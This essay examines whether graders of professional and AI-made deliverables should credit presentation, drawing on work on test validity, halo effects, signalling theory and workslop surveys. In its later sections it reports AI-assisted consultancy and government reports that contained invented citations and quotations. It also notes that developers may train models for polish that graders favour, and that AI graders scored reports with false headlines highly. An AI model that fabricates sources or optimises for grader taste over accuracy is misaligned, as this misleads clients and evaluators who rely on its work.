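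Winning is also a poor measure of how well a brief serves the judge. If a clear brief lets a judge see quickly that the client has a bad case, the court benefits even though the client loses. The study does count against the narrower claim that lawyers can win more appeals just by using shorter words and sentences.

Comprehension is a more direct test. In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson gave lawyers contract passages in traditional legal language and in plainer language with the same meaning. The lawyers understood and remembered the plainer passages better, and thought the plain contracts would be just as enforceable. This result is similar to the medical one. Even experienced professionals reading familiar kinds of documents take in less when the writing is hard to follow.

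### Clients can like what doesn't help them

A client may enjoy an attractive slide deck and learn nothing from it. If value depended on what clients like, that enjoyment would add to the deck's value.

Hegarty, Smallman, Stull and colleagues showed in *Naïve Cartography* (2009) that preferences can mislead. Some people chose weather maps with realistic detail and extra variables, even though these features slowed them down when they read information from the maps.

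In a trial with medical and psychology students, the format they rated easier to understand did not always produce more correct answers. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, showed all 329 students both natural frequencies and odds, such as "10 to 990". On a scale from −50 (very hard to understand) to 50 (very easy), the median rating was 19 for natural frequencies and −15 for odds. When students interpreted one positive test, their results matched the ratings, with 36.2% correct using frequencies and 21.6% using odds. When the patient tested positive twice, the order reversed, with 4.9% correct using frequencies and 10.6% using odds.

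A format that makes one calculation easy can make the next one harder. In the odds version, a positive result multiplies the first number by eight, so the odds of infection go from 10:990 to 80:990 after one positive test and 640:990 after two. With frequencies, the student has to turn the counts back into rates to work out how many of the 8 infected people and 95 uninfected people who tested positive once would do so again.

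The students rated how easy the statistics were to understand, not how well each format would work for the two-test problem, so their ratings weren't mistaken. But a grader who used those ratings to choose a format for that problem would have picked the worse one. Success rates were very low with both formats, and neither format would be a good way to tell a patient the result.

This is consistent with the claim that work is valuable for what it lets its user do, but it shows that a client's liking is imperfect evidence of that value. A grader's preference is also imperfect evidence, especially when the grader looks at a deliverable without trying to use it. A more informative test would have graders answer questions from each file, such as what price the memo recommends and which year's earnings it uses, and would record their speed and accuracy.

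### Design can serve the seller

A more serious worry is that presentation can manipulate readers as well as help them. In an example from Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 4 of every 1,000 women who don't take part in breast cancer screening die of the disease within ten years, compared with 3 of every 1,000 who do. It is correct to describe this benefit either as a 25% reduction in the risk of death or as one fewer death per 1,000 women, but the 25% figure makes screening look more effective. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer wrote in 2004 that cancer organizations and health departments were still giving women that figure, and that many people wrongly thought it meant saving 25 of every 100 women.

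*How to Confuse with Statistics* (Krämer and Gigerenzer, 2005) shows that people who want to mislead can exploit confusion over probabilities in much the same way. In the DNA study, a prosecutor who cared only about convictions would have had a reason to choose the format that fewer readers understood.

A defender of presentation can reply that such designs fail the test of value to the user. A screening leaflet is for a woman deciding whether to be screened, and a format that leaves her with a false belief about her chances makes her decision worse. By the standard that separates presentation from substance, that is an error in substance even though every number in the leaflet is true, so the leaflet should get no credit for being easy to read.

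The reply works less well when the reader and the user have different interests. A legal brief serves a client who wants to win, but the judge who reads it wants to decide correctly. A sales deck serves the seller, while the buyer bears the cost of a bad purchase. Persuasion is part of the job in these cases, and doing it well gives the client something of value. Unless the deck misleads, a grader can reasonably credit its persuasive design as value to the seller, but not to the buyer. Many deliverables serve both the writer's interests and the reader's. A bank that recommends an acquisition may earn a fee only if the deal goes ahead, so the client should want a deck that makes the weak assumptions as easy to find as the expected profit.

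A grader can test for this by asking whether readers would object if they saw how else the author could have presented the same facts. A woman who saw both versions of the screening figures might well resent having been shown only the 25%. A manager who saw Tufte's title for the Columbia slide would have preferred it. By contrast, few buyers would complain that a memo put the price in its first line.

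### Which kinds of presentation the evidence supports

The case for **files that open and display properly** needs no experiment.

**Order and emphasis** have the strongest support, if the category includes wording and the way numbers are expressed. The medical and legal experiments presented the same facts in different ways and measured what readers understood, and the effects were large even among professionals. But the best order or format depends on what the reader has to do next, so a grader who rewards a familiar format, such as a table or a summary box, without considering that task may be rewarding the wrong thing.

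The argument for **traceable sources and formulas** is stronger than the experimental evidence. The study of named cells shows that a feature can look transparent without helping people find errors, so graders should follow a few links and formulas themselves instead of giving credit just because they are there.

**Conventions of the trade** help readers who know them. Bankers and chartered accountants can mark their inputs differently and both be right, because the benefit comes from everyone in one workplace doing the same thing. A grader from one firm may therefore mark down a file for following another firm's conventions, even when those conventions suit its intended reader.

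The argument that presentation is part of the value does not support decoration. In the weather-map study, extra realism slowed some of the people who chose it. A grader who prefers a deliverable for its colour gradient needs another reason to call it better work.

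## The case that rewarding polish is a measurement error

A memo can serve its reader well and still be poor evidence of how well its author reasons. Critics of polish can therefore accept that a clear layout is valuable and object only when it affects a score that people read as a measure of something else, such as accuracy. Someone choosing an AI model to value companies, for example, wants to know how often it gets the price right. If graders score the model higher because they like tidy tables, it will look better at valuing companies than it is.

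### Two ways for a score to mislead

In psychology, a test's construct is the quality it claims to measure. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), described two threats to a test's validity. One is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something outside the construct affects the scores. If the questions in a history exam are needlessly hard to read, weak readers get lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. Marks can also be too high, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test happens to know the piece. The other is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of what it claims to measure, as a driving test held entirely in a car park would.

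The dispute about polish involves both irrelevant variance and underrepresentation. Suppose a test claims to measure how useful a memo is to a buyer. If graders give credit for a colour gradient behind the title, irrelevant variance enters the score. If the test checks only whether the memo contains the right price, it underrepresents usefulness, because a price on page 30 earns as much as one in the first line. Lau and colleagues make the second criticism of GDPval and APEX-Agents, two rivals to their own test. The bankers they worked with said that incomplete rubrics could give high scores to unusable files.

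Preventing a test from rewarding irrelevant features can make it miss relevant ones, and the reverse is also true. If a test designer tells graders to ignore appearance, a decorative gradient won't affect the score, but neither will useful headings or a summary. All three count if the designer asks for "a professional look." Messick thought every assessment has both problems to some degree.

### Is appearance outside the construct?

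The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test should measure its construct and nothing else.
2. Graders' verdicts move with a deliverable's appearance.
3. Appearance lies outside the construct.
4. So those movements are error.

Defenders of presentation can accept the first premise because it leaves open how broad the construct should be. GDPval is meant to measure performance on economically valuable tasks, and a construct that broad can include layout. A critic can reply that a broad construct becomes a problem when someone uses the score to support a narrow claim.

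The third premise is therefore true of some claims and false of others. Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, so marks for clear explanation would distort the score. But that skill is part of "mathematical power", a broader ability defined in the standards of the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, so the same marks would belong in a test of that ability.

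Suppose a grader compares the two memos and prefers Memo B, which is well presented but has the wrong price. People could draw at least three conclusions from that verdict.

| Claim | Does appearance belong in the construct? | Does the verdict support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A client would choose Memo B | Yes, including decoration if clients like it | Yes, if clients read as the grader did |
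| Memo B would help a buyer more | Only the features that serve the buyer | Only if the grader knew about the wrong price |
| Memo B's author reasons better about prices | No | No |

The verdict is usable as it stands for a company that wants to know which files its customers will pick, but not for a bank that wants a model to check valuations, because it favours the author who used the wrong year's earnings.

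Messick pointed out that if a job requires reading skill as well as subject knowledge, a test that demands both may predict job performance, even though it is a distorted measure of the knowledge alone. Similarly, a firm hiring an analyst who will also write to clients could reasonably base its choice on graders' overall verdicts, but it shouldn't cite those verdicts as proof that the analyst is good at analysis.

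Researchers who study writing tests have a similar dispute about length. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues note in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (2020) that length strongly influences judgments of a text, and that people disagree about whether it is part of writing ability or a source of bias. A longer essay may contain more ideas or may only look more thorough.

### Why more graders don't solve the problem

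Even if appearance is outside the construct, a defender might hope that its effects average out over many graders. Random errors do, but a shared taste for polish doesn't. Suppose each grader's mark is

T + bP + e

where T is the quality of the reasoning, P is how polished the file looks, b is how much polish raises marks, and e is the grader's own random error. Averaging the marks of nine independent graders cuts the typical size of the random error to a third but leaves bP unchanged.

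Agreement between graders doesn't rule the problem out either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who collected lawyers' judgments of AI-written legal work in *JudgmentBench*, warn that graders can agree because they respond to the same surface features, which may be only loosely related to quality. Some of the agreement between GDPval's graders could come from shared taste.

Models still differ in polish, as GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor did on AA-Briefcase in September 2026, and those differences can affect how models rank. If two models produce equally polished files, the polish term bP is the same for both and drops out of the comparison.

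### Essays with the same content

The clearest evidence that appearance can cause errors in assessment comes from essay marking. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined the results of 17 papers on the subject. In nearly all the experiments, teachers, trainee teachers or college instructors marked two versions of a student's text. The content was the same, but one version might have spelling mistakes and the other none.

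An effect size here is the difference between the two versions' average marks, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the marks are. An effect of −0.5 means the altered version scored half a standard deviation lower.

| Change to the essay | Average effect | Results for content marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor handwriting | −0.76 | 5 of 9 |
| Spelling errors | −0.38 | 4 of 5 |
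| Grammar errors | −0.56 | 3 of 5 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | −0.48 | 0 of 7 |

The last column matters because spelling and grammar are arguably part of good writing, so taking off marks for mistakes is defensible when scorers are judging the quality of the writing. This defence fails when they are judging content. In a 1967 experiment, 150 teachers marked a school essay for content. The version with 18 grammar errors scored 0.49 standard deviations lower than the version with none, and misspelling 5% of the words lowered the score by 0.50. The ideas were the same in every version, so the lower marks were errors in measuring content.

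The size of the effect varies a lot. Poor handwriting lowered school pupils' scores by 1.03 standard deviations on average and college students' scores by only 0.39. In the one spelling experiment that used a college student's essay, misspelling 13% of the words made almost no difference.

Graham and colleagues express the school handwriting result as a fall from the 50th percentile to between the 22nd and the 10th. That may exaggerate how far a pupil would fall in a class. In many of the experiments, large numbers of scorers marked the same one or two essays, so the spread of marks partly reflects disagreement between scorers rather than differences between pupils.

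A neater look does not always raise marks. Typing made the essays easier to read, but scorers marked them lower than the handwritten originals with the same errors. In an earlier study that Graham and colleagues describe, scorers seemed to expect a more finished product from typed text and to give handwritten text the benefit of the doubt. A grader might likewise be harsher on a small mistake in a slick slide deck than on the same mistake in rough notes.

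Scorers can learn to avoid these errors. Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, gave some scorers extra training on why typed and handwritten essays get different marks, with practice in scoring both. According to Graham and colleagues, the training also covered spelling errors and encouraged scorers to think about what was influencing them before they settled on a mark. The effect of typing on marks shrank to −0.03. Ordinary rubric training hadn't removed it in any of the studies. This suggests that scorers had been marking typed essays down out of habit rather than considered judgment, since they stopped once they knew about it.

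### What carries over to client work

When scorers in these experiments were marking content, the construct was fixed and didn't include handwriting. But a client who asks for a slide deck has asked for a particular form, so a grader who takes off marks for overflowing text is judging something the client requested. Even when a client doesn't mention form, a board has to be able to act on a board paper, whereas nobody needs to act on a pupil's essay about a novel.

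The graders differ too. Most scorers in the handwriting, spelling and grammar experiments had no training in marking the essays, and many were student teachers. GDPval's graders were experienced and took their time, so they may be less easily swayed by polish, although the essay studies can't show that.

A mark labelled "content" can change when the content hasn't, and that finding does carry over. If a test reports a separate score for accuracy or reasoning, that score should measure only accuracy or reasoning, and a client's wish for a good-looking file doesn't justify letting layout affect it.

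### Professionals judging flawed AI work

Researchers could easily adapt the essay design by taking an AI-made financial model with a known error, producing a plain version and a polished one, and having professionals grade both. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this and report the grades, though several studies come close.

Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* reports the software company's experiment, in which 903 office workers reviewed a proposal to reduce IT help desk requests. The proposal had two planted flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the fall in requests. Each reviewer saw a rough version, a version polished by AI, or the polished version labelled as an early draft.

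Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure. These figures are relative, so if half the reviewers of the rough version had noticed the missing plan, 39% of those who saw the polished one would have. Polish also made reviewers 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalized.

The experiment is good evidence that polish can mask errors. But the polish included replacing plain words with business language, and reviewers read the result 31% more slowly. A document that is harder to read is presented worse, however professional it looks. A defender of presentation can therefore argue that the experiment counts against jargon and has little to do with headings or summary tables.

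Difficult wording probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Atlassian found that adding an "early draft" label and a request for feedback almost entirely removed the effect, without any change to the proposal. Reviewers of the unlabelled version may have assumed that the work was finished and looked less carefully for problems. But the request for feedback might have made reviewers of either version look harder, and Atlassian didn't try it on the rough one.

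Polish didn't meaningfully change how often managers or people over 45 spotted the flaws. If the same is true of experienced graders, masking may affect tests like GDPval less than the overall figures suggest.

Lau and colleagues (April 2026) provide more direct evidence about professionals. Bankers compared pairs of AI-made deliverables without knowing which model had made them, and said which they preferred for formatting, for accuracy and overall. For 30 pairs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, Lau and colleagues compared these preferences with rubric scores that gave most weight to technical correctness. Leaving out ties, the bankers preferred the higher-scoring file in 82.6% of accuracy judgments, 75.9% of overall judgments and 51.7% of formatting judgments.

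The bankers' overall verdicts agreed with the rubric much more often than their verdicts on formatting did, which makes it unlikely that appearance alone decided them. In a separate exercise, 21 bankers made 172 ratings of files from the same two models and never chose "sendable as-is".

But when Lau and colleagues later questioned the bankers who had made the comparisons, many admitted overlooking critical checks, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet were formulas or typed numbers. The study had no plainly formatted version for comparison, so it isn't clear whether good formatting made the bankers less careful or they would have skipped the checks anyway.

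Experts often miss errors even when presentation doesn't vary. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A study that used only polished files and found that graders missed half the mistakes would therefore tell us little about the effect of polish.

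The same caution applies to AI graders. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a November test in which seven models marked copies of a project, each with one planted error. The original had scored 95%. The mark fell substantially only when a script generated random numbers and labelled them as official earthquake data, and not when the headline stated the wrong main finding. An AI grader can evidently give high marks to a report with a false headline, but the experiment doesn't show that the report's appearance was the reason.

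Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion as Atlassian's experiment, but more weakly. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or an app, with 8,621 in which it didn't. When there was an artifact, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* notes that the data are correlational. Some users may also have checked the artifact after leaving the conversation.

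### Counting good layout twice

Even when a test scores presentation separately, presentation can still affect the score for accuracy. This usually happens through a halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of a piece of work influences the marks for its individual qualities. Yang and colleagues list this as a known weakness of scoring with rubrics.

Suppose a rubric gives accuracy 70% of the weight and presentation 30%, with each marked out of 10. A grader who isn't influenced by layout would give these marks:

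| | Accuracy | Presentation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memo A | 9 | 3 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 |
| Memo B | 6 | 9 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9 |

Memo A wins. Now suppose Memo B's tidy table makes the grader slightly more confident in the memo's figures, so the grader raises its accuracy mark from 6 to 7. Memo B's total becomes 7.6, and it wins instead.

Under the rubric's 30% weight for presentation, Memo B's six-point lead should be worth 6 × 0.3, or 1.8 points. The extra accuracy mark adds 0.7, which brings the advantage to 2.5 points. Layout therefore has an effective weight of about 42% (2.5 ÷ 6) instead of the intended 30%.

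Memo A loses only when the rubric awards presentation marks and there is also a halo effect. Without the halo effect, Memo A wins by 0.3. If the rubric scored only accuracy, Memo A would win 9 to 7 even with the halo effect. Anyone who adds presentation marks to a rubric, perhaps so that it doesn't undercount usefulness, should therefore check whether graders are already rewarding layout under another heading.

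Defenders can point out that one feature sometimes deserves credit twice. A live formula, for example, makes a spreadsheet work properly and makes it easier to check. Lau and colleagues' rubrics have separate categories for technical correctness, which includes spreadsheet integrity, and for transparency, so the same formula could reasonably earn credit in both. This isn't a halo effect, because the formula does both jobs, and the rubric's author can account for the overlap when setting the weights.

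Files with high presentation marks may also tend to have high accuracy marks because careful authors do both well, so the correlation doesn't prove double counting. The way to test for double counting is to change the layout, keep every figure the same, and see whether the accuracy mark changes. Some of the change could still be legitimate if the new layout let graders confirm a correct figure they had doubted. But if graders give a wrong price a higher accuracy mark when it appears in a better table, the increase is an error.

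## Polish as evidence of careful work, and what AI changes

A grader who gives Memo B a higher accuracy mark because of its tidy table may have a reason. Nobody can check everything in a long report, so the grader uses the table as a clue to the parts they haven't checked. An author who took care over the table may also have taken care over the figures.

Polish can be worth rewarding as evidence of careful work or because it helps the reader directly, as a clear layout does, and either reason can hold without the other. A spotless title page doesn't help anyone, but it might suggest a careful author. A summary that an AI model wrote in ten seconds might save the reader an hour, but the reader can't tell from it how careful the author was.

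### Why polish used to suggest care

Economists call this kind of clue a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, employers can't observe ability directly, but they can infer something about it from an applicant's education if able people find education easier to get.

Polish is evidence of careful work only if it costs careless authors more than careful ones; it isn't enough that polishing takes effort. Suppose a client gives anyone who delivers a polished report further work worth $2,000. A careful author already has the figures in order and can polish the report with $1,000 worth of time. A careless author would need $3,000 worth, because setting out the calculation in a table exposes gaps that they would then have to fill. The careful author gains $1,000 by polishing, while the careless author would lose $1,000 and so doesn't polish, which lets the client tell them apart. If an AI model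 cuts the cost to $20 for both, both will polish their reports and the client can't tell who was careful.

Polish can be evidence of careful work even when authors aren't trying to impress anyone, because people who proofread out of habit may also check their sums out of habit. But the evidence was never perfect, since a firm could always hire a good designer to make a bad analysis look better.

### How much a polished report reveals

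Suppose 70% of the reports a client receives are sound. Before AI, 80% of the sound reports and 30% of the unsound ones look polished. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a polished report is sound is

(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 ÷ 0.65 = 86%

AI then raises the polished shares to 95% of sound reports and 90% of unsound ones, and the chance falls to

(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.665 ÷ 0.935 = 71%

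That is barely better than the 70% chance for a report picked at random. The same figures for 1,000 reports are:

| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polished and sound | 560 | 665 |
| Polished and unsound | 90 | 270 |
| Plain and sound | 140 | 35 |
| Plain and unsound | 210 | 30 |
| Chance that a polished report is sound | 86% | 71% |
| Chance that a plain report is sound | 40% | 54% |

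The reports are no worse than before, but a client who accepts every polished one without checking now accepts 270 unsound reports instead of 90. A plain look is also weaker evidence than before that a report is unsound.

AI might also change the share of reports that are sound. If it raised that share from 70% to 90%, a polished report would be sound 90.5% of the time, more often than before AI. The client could then trust reports more, but seeing that a report was polished would raise the chance that it was sound by only half a percentage point.

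Polish also matters less as evidence of careful work once someone has checked the work directly. A grader who knows that Memo B uses the wrong year's earnings learns nothing more about that figure from the tidy table. GDPval's graders had the source files and plenty of time, so they should have needed such evidence less than a manager who has only five minutes.

Spence's reasoning is even weaker when an AI model is the author. A model can format a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and a developer who knows that graders like polish has a reason to train for it. Polish and accuracy can also change differently from one model to the next, as they did between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor.

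### Job applications before and after AI

The best evidence that AI has weakened a signal comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the website added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

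Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. The other four covered general qualities such as relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, but proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier application got no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

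They then estimated how the score and the price affected an applicant's chance of getting the job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped as much as cutting the price by $25.67. In applications after March 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Most bids were between $30 and $250, so $25.67 was a substantial advantage.

Employers had good reason to pay less attention. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the 18-point scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 that link had disappeared. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a good rating almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer reliably infer it from the proposal. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

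To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then simulated it with written proposals that carried no information. The most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulated loss of information is larger than the one in the data.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also studied Freelancer and agree that AI made cover letters less informative. But they found no evidence that this had affected wages or the overall rate at which workers and employers matched. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the hiring rate falls by only 1.5% and wages by 5%. The large change is in which workers get the jobs, and that could happen even if the overall rate stayed stable.

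Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright ran experiments with job candidates and entrepreneurs for *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* and found that access to AI made candidates' pitches better but more alike. Evaluators' errors in judging expertise rose by the equivalent of 4% to 9%. Evaluators also wanted about 6% to 9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background investigations. Spence's theory predicts this reaction when a signal becomes easier to produce.

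The general mechanism probably carries over to memos and financial models, since AI makes a careless analyst's report look better just as it does a careless applicant's proposal. The dollar figures don't carry over, because a client keeps a report and uses it, while an employer has no use for a proposal after choosing whom to hire. Nearly all of the proposal's value lies in what the employer can learn from it about the worker. Galdin and Silbert make a related distinction between writing to persuade and writing to inform. When writing takes less effort, a market that relies on persuasion being hard to produce can suffer, but useful information can also become easier to provide.

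Polish may have been a weak signal even before AI. Galdin and Silbert found that employers paid a premium for tailoring, but found no statistically significant premium for the general criteria, which included clear English and a professional tone. An applicant has to engage with the job to tailor a proposal, but can send the same well-written text to every employer. Similarly, a recommendation that addresses the client's actual problem was probably always better evidence of care than a handsome template.

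### Polished work that leaves the job to its reader

In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use the word "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but doesn't do the job. The sender saves time, but the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo the work.

Their evidence is an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025, by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received, and that each incident took them an average of one hour and 56 minutes. From those times and respondents' salaries, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people, 40% of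 them affected, that comes to

$186 × 12 × 4,000 = $8.9m a year

which BetterUp rounds to $9m.

The calculation treats all of that time as a loss caused by AI. Collins, in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that people sent each other sloppy work long before AI, and that the survey doesn't measure how much time such work would have wasted without it. The survey also counts bad AI work that people noticed but leaves out good AI work that saved them time.

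The first objection seems to make a large difference. Alex Liebscher, one of the survey's researchers, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that employees spent about 20 minutes more on each instance than they would have if the sender hadn't used AI. That is about a sixth of the total time. If the cost shrinks in proportion, AI accounts for about $32 of the $186 a month and about $1.5m of the $9m a year. BetterUp calls the $9m a floor because it leaves out harm such as damaged working relationships, but the time lost directly to AI could be worth much less. BetterUp also sells coaching as a remedy for workslop, so it benefits from a large estimate.

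The survey also could not count polished work that readers wrongly took to be good, because respondents could report only what they had recognized as workslop.

The 2026 follow-ups add to the survey but don't fill these gaps. In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) reported from the same 1,150 responses that 53% of people admitted to sending workslop at least some of the time. They blame overloaded teams and vague orders to use AI. BetterUp's *Workslop* describes a larger survey that had reached nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and the UK by March 2026. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted to sending it.

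In the original survey, about half of the recipients who noticed that polished work had little substance thought the sender less capable and reliable than before, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy. An author who expects to lose a colleague's trust this way has a reason to check a report before sending it. That could restore some of polish's value as evidence of careful work, but only when recipients find the problem.

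Some readers may now distrust AI-assisted work too much. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted employees who hadn't used AI 68% of the time and employees who had used it 24% of the time. In the Bayes example, a client who learns that polish has become uninformative should return to the 70% average for all reports. Going much lower would make sense only if reports written with AI were less often sound.

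### Finished reports with invented sources

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of its welfare compliance system, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000. The report had footnotes, a reference list and a quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the quotation was made up and three of the academic references didn't exist.

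Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in welfare law, spotted the errors. A senior official at the department (DEWR) then asked Deloitte to check every reference and give a personal assurance that the corrected report would be right, according to emails the department has released. In October, Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, and the department replaced the report with a version that removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes. According to BusinessNow.mt, the new version disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the original hadn't mentioned.

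Rudge noticed that Deloitte's corrections sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or six new ones, NDTV reported. If Deloitte had based a claim on a real source and only cited it wrongly, one corrected reference would have been enough. The replacements suggest that Deloitte wrote some claims first and found sources for them later.

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on April 10, 2026. The news site News24 then found that several journals in its reference list were fictitious. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on April 26 and said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) reports that Malatsi later admitted that those responsible hadn't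 questioned the bibliography, and that the new draft has been delayed until March 2027.

Other large consultancies have had similar trouble. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents over fabrications and mangled citations (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). In July 2026, the Financial Times confirmed fake footnotes and made-up sources in four PwC reports. In November, Accenture was accused of publishing a research paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

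These cases made the news because the organizations are prominent and somebody looked up the references, so they aren't evidence of how many polished reports contain fabrications. They do show that a high fee, a famous name and even a Cabinet's approval don't guarantee that anyone has checked the sources.

### Presentation that a reader can check

People who treat polish as evidence of care can reply that some kinds of presentation still reveal it. A reader can test a live formula or a link to the exact page that supports a figure, so these are harder to fake than a colour scheme, which is as easy to add to a wrong analysis as to a right one.

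A citation is reliable evidence of careful work only if someone checks it. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) describes PwC's claim that 70% of Middle Eastern chief executives expected AI to reshape their business. PwC cited its own survey, but the footnote linked to a news article that never mentioned it. The link would have looked like a sign of care to anyone who didn't open it, though opening it would have revealed the problem in minutes.

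An unopened link can still be weak evidence of careful work if authors expect readers to open some links and expect consequences for false ones. Each link that a reader checks and finds to be real strengthens the evidence. Suppose a tenth of a report's references are invented. A reader who checks five at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one invented reference (1 − 0.9⁵), and would need to check 22 to have a 90% chance. If half the references are invented, checking five gives a 97% chance. Five good references therefore make widespread invention unlikely but can't rule out a few false ones.

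A passed check is also evidence only about what the reader checked. Memo B could have a live formula in every cell and still start from the forecast earnings. The formulas would show that $298m follows from $46m, but someone would have to compare the $46m with the buyer's instructions.

Much of the care in AI-assisted work now comes after the draft is written. In interviews for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses said AI drafts were valuable mainly once someone had made them safe to send to clients. Their effort had moved from writing to verifying claims and working out where information came from. Smooth prose and a neat layout don't show readers that work, but a working source link or a note of what the author checked could.

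So the reply is right about which features deserve credit, but their value no longer depends on how much effort they took. If an AI model adds a correct source link in a second, the link is weak evidence of the author's diligence, but it is just as useful to a reader who wants to check the figure. That usefulness is the direct reason for valuing presentation, and it remains even when polish takes little effort.

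Polish is weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be, but it still counts in some settings. Employers on Freelancer.com still gave some weight to tailored proposals in 2024, and a client who knows that an author works without AI can still infer some care from a polished report. A grader who doesn't know how a file was made should give Memo B credit for a table that lets the buyer follow the calculation, but shouldn't trust the earnings figure more because of the table.

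## How task instructions define quality

The request determines much of what counts as good presentation. A table showing how a price was calculated helps a buyer who wants to follow the calculation, but is no use to one who asked to be texted the price. No request covers everything, so graders fill the gaps with the customs of their trade or their own preferences.

### Four sources of a presentation standard

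When a grader takes marks off a memo for its layout, the standard behind the deduction could come from four places.

| Source | Example | Should it count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An explicit request | The client asks for one page | Yes |
| The purpose and audience | Board members will vote on the price, so they need to find it quickly | Yes |
| A custom of the trade | Bankers mark typed inputs in blue | Yes, if a competent professional given this task would know it |
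| The grader's own taste | The grader dislikes serif fonts | No |

A standard should count if the client has a reason to want it met and the author could have known about it. An explicit request easily meets both conditions and can make even decoration a requirement, as when a client wants a gradient behind the title to match the other decks at an event. Naming a purpose or an audience is almost as clear. If a client says that a board will vote on the price, the author should know to make the price easy to find, even if the client never mentions layout.

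Customs count because clients rely on them without saying so. Nobody asks a lawyer to number the pages of a contract, but a lawyer who left the numbers out couldn't defend this by saying that the client never asked. This applies only to customs that a competent outsider would know, so it doesn't cover a firm's slide template, which outsiders wouldn't know about.

The grader's taste fails both parts of the test, because the client has no reason to care about it and the author had no way to learn of it.

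US sales law sorts a seller's duties in a similar way. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a buyer can hold a seller to an express promise. The buyer can also expect goods that suit a particular purpose, if the seller had reason to know the purpose and that the buyer was relying on the seller's judgment. The buyer can also expect the seller to follow trade practices that are regular enough to justify that expectation. If a practice conflicts with an express term, the express term wins. By the same logic, a client who asks for black type throughout should get it, even if bankers usually use another color for inputs.

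An experienced grader's taste may be knowledge that the grader can't put into words. A designer who finds a slide crowded, for example, may be right that an audience would struggle with it. In that case other designers or a few test readers should share the reaction, because it is evidence about the audience, and if they don't, it was probably only personal preference.

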